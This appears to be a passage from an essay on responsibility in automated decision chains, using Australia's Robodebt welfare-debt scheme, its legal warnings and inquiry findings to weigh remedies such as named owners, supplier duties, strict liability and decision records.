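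Kropp and Renner (2026) argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that action and responsibility arise from the whole network of people and devices, and that assigning responsibility to separate parts is ineffective. Their example is a boy with a compulsion to wash his hands, whose therapists offer him a wristband that measures signs of stress and alerts him when they rise. Poor calibration or flawed data could mislead him. His family might also start avoiding stressful situations, which would make his anxiety worse.

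That describes the causes well, but it gives the boy's parents nobody to complain to. Kropp and Renner accept that people need to hold one another responsible. They also say the decisive moment is when an organisation decides to bring AI into its existing structure, which no AI system decides. This also answers Matthias, because somebody chose to use the machine even if nobody could predict what it would do.

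### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much responsibility an investigation can find in a chain that seemed to have no single author. The Department of Human Services (DHS) sent the tax office a file of welfare recipients, and the tax office matched them with employers' pay records and sent the results back, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes. A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, later reconstructed what DHS did with the results. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog, reproduces much of its overview:

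1. An automated system compared the pay that employers had reported with the income that a person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided the pay evenly among the fortnights of the period, often a whole year.
4. If the average for a fortnight was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system recorded a debt, and DHS could add a 10% penalty. It recovered the money from benefits or tax refunds, or through debt collectors.

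Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work. In the other 13 fortnights of the year she earned nothing, reported that, and received benefits. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight without work. If she confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, she would trigger the calculation that put her in debt. The law based benefits on actual fortnightly income so that people would get help when they needed it.

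DHS had compared such records for years, but it had treated a difference only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking employers for details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the expected savings depended on removing staff from most cases. DHS left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

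Trials in 2015 showed that only about 40% of people made contact. DHS nevertheless went from a test with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By 27 January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online process.

The government had expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. *Accountability and justice*, a submission calling for a Royal Commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* puts the number of people who received debt notices higher, at 526,000. The scheme cost the government about A$565 million instead of saving money, according to AIhub's *The flawed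 algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links the scheme to a number of suicides.

Officials had warnings before the scheme began and throughout its life. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) and the Royal Commission's overview together give this sequence:

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS) advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | A briefing in February 2015 told ministers that the plan would need new legislation |
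| March 2015 | The earlier advice still stood | The proposal for Cabinet left out averaging and said that no legislation was necessary; a Cabinet committee approved it |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | DHS paused the scheme for improvements but kept averaging |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for DSS's legal advice | DSS officials supplied the 2014 advice with a false explanation that the plan had since changed; the Ombudsman found the scheme lawful |
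| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke the law | In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone |

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero.

The calculation was simple and several officials knew it was legally doubtful, so this was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer needed legislation, whether because it had dropped averaging or for some other reason. A binding condition disappeared from a document as it passed between departments, much as conditions do in handovers between AI agents, but here investigators found intentional deception.

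Authority and knowledge were still partly in different hands. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, took the proposal to Cabinet. AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme* reports that the Royal Commission found he had "allowed cabinet to be misled", and that he called the findings about him wrong and unsubstantiated. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption commission later found no corrupt conduct by him and attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. But he had signed the February briefing that mentioned legislation, so one can still ask whether he should have checked why the need for it had disappeared within weeks.

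The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose penalties (IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*). It began an investigation in April 2025 and reported in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

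The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither of them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. Criminal courts can't use key admissions that people made during its investigation. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026) describes reactions to the lack of charges, including one from a Melbourne mother. The welfare agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

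### Four remedies

A government or an office could try to prevent such an outcome in several ways, which do different things for someone like the cook.

| Remedy | Could it prevent the demand? | Would it compensate her if nobody was careless? |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for the whole chain | Yes, if the owner understands the chain and can halt it | Only if the office has promised to pay |
| Duties on each supplier | Yes, if they cover how others use the result | Not usually |
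| Strict liability | Indirectly, by making mistakes expensive | Yes |
| Records of each decision | Only if somebody reads them in time | No, but they would help her prove the mistake |

The person named as responsible for an outcome needs information as well as a title. Ministers and department heads were in charge of Robodebt, but some of them could say that nobody had told them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) therefore recommended that every new proposal to Cabinet state whether it needs legislation and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that the public service commissioner be able to investigate former agency heads, so that they couldn't escape scrutiny by leaving.

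An office can assign responsibilities before it buys a program. Adensamer and colleagues developed a digital tool for this, VerA, with Vienna's Chamber of Labour. It helps an organisation match people with tasks and spot unassigned duties or conflicts of interest between the people responsible.

**Duties on suppliers** cover parts of the chain that the owner can't see. Program B's supplier could be required to state what its label assumes about the input, and the tax authority to explain that the months in its data show when employers paid. Robodebt needed something similar, since an expert working for the Royal Commission found that the exchange between DHS and the tax office lacked proper governance and controls. The Royal Commission recommended legal advice on the whole exchange and proper documentation of every step. But unless somebody is responsible for the combination, each supplier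 can meet its own duties while the chain still produces false debts.

**Strict liability** means an organisation pays for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. It suits the problem of many hands because the cook wouldn't have to find out who made the mistake. She could claim from the office, which could then try to recover the money from its suppliers.

Compensation would also change whether careful review is worth the money. Suppose the office owes €100 for every wrongful demand and a caseworker's time costs €40 an hour. Reviewing the 600 riskiest flags takes 100 hours, so it costs €4,000. It prevents 400 wrongful demands, which saves €40,000 in compensation. But if only one person in 20 claims, the saving falls to €2,000, which is less than the review costs. The office should therefore pay automatically whenever it finds a mistake, and somebody outside the office should check whether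 it is looking for mistakes.

Existing law offers the cook little of this. The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive with AI in mind, as Buddeberg notes, and the new version covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for injuries and for damage to property or data, and a false debt normally doesn't count as any of these. When a public office does pay, taxpayers fund the payment, so the officials who approved the chain may hardly notice the cost.

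Records would let an investigator establish who knew what. The lineage that Darapaneni and colleagues propose could show when February disappeared and which program first labelled the difference a debt. In Robodebt, the instructions for the 2014 legal advice showed that the lawyers had considered essentially the same plan. The Royal Commission found that DSS had deliberately withheld those instructions from the Ombudsman.

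Outsiders therefore need the power to obtain records. The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on agencies to assist the Ombudsman, publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and a body to audit them. The Australian Government accepted the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The anti-corruption commission reports that the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman are in place. There has been less progress on automated decisions, and the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of them in March 2026 (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026). Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms do more to protect individual rights than to remove the structural causes of such schemes.

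Claimants, like investigators, need the records. Robodebt's notices didn't show how the system had calculated a debt, so even someone who had kept every payslip couldn't see which step to dispute.
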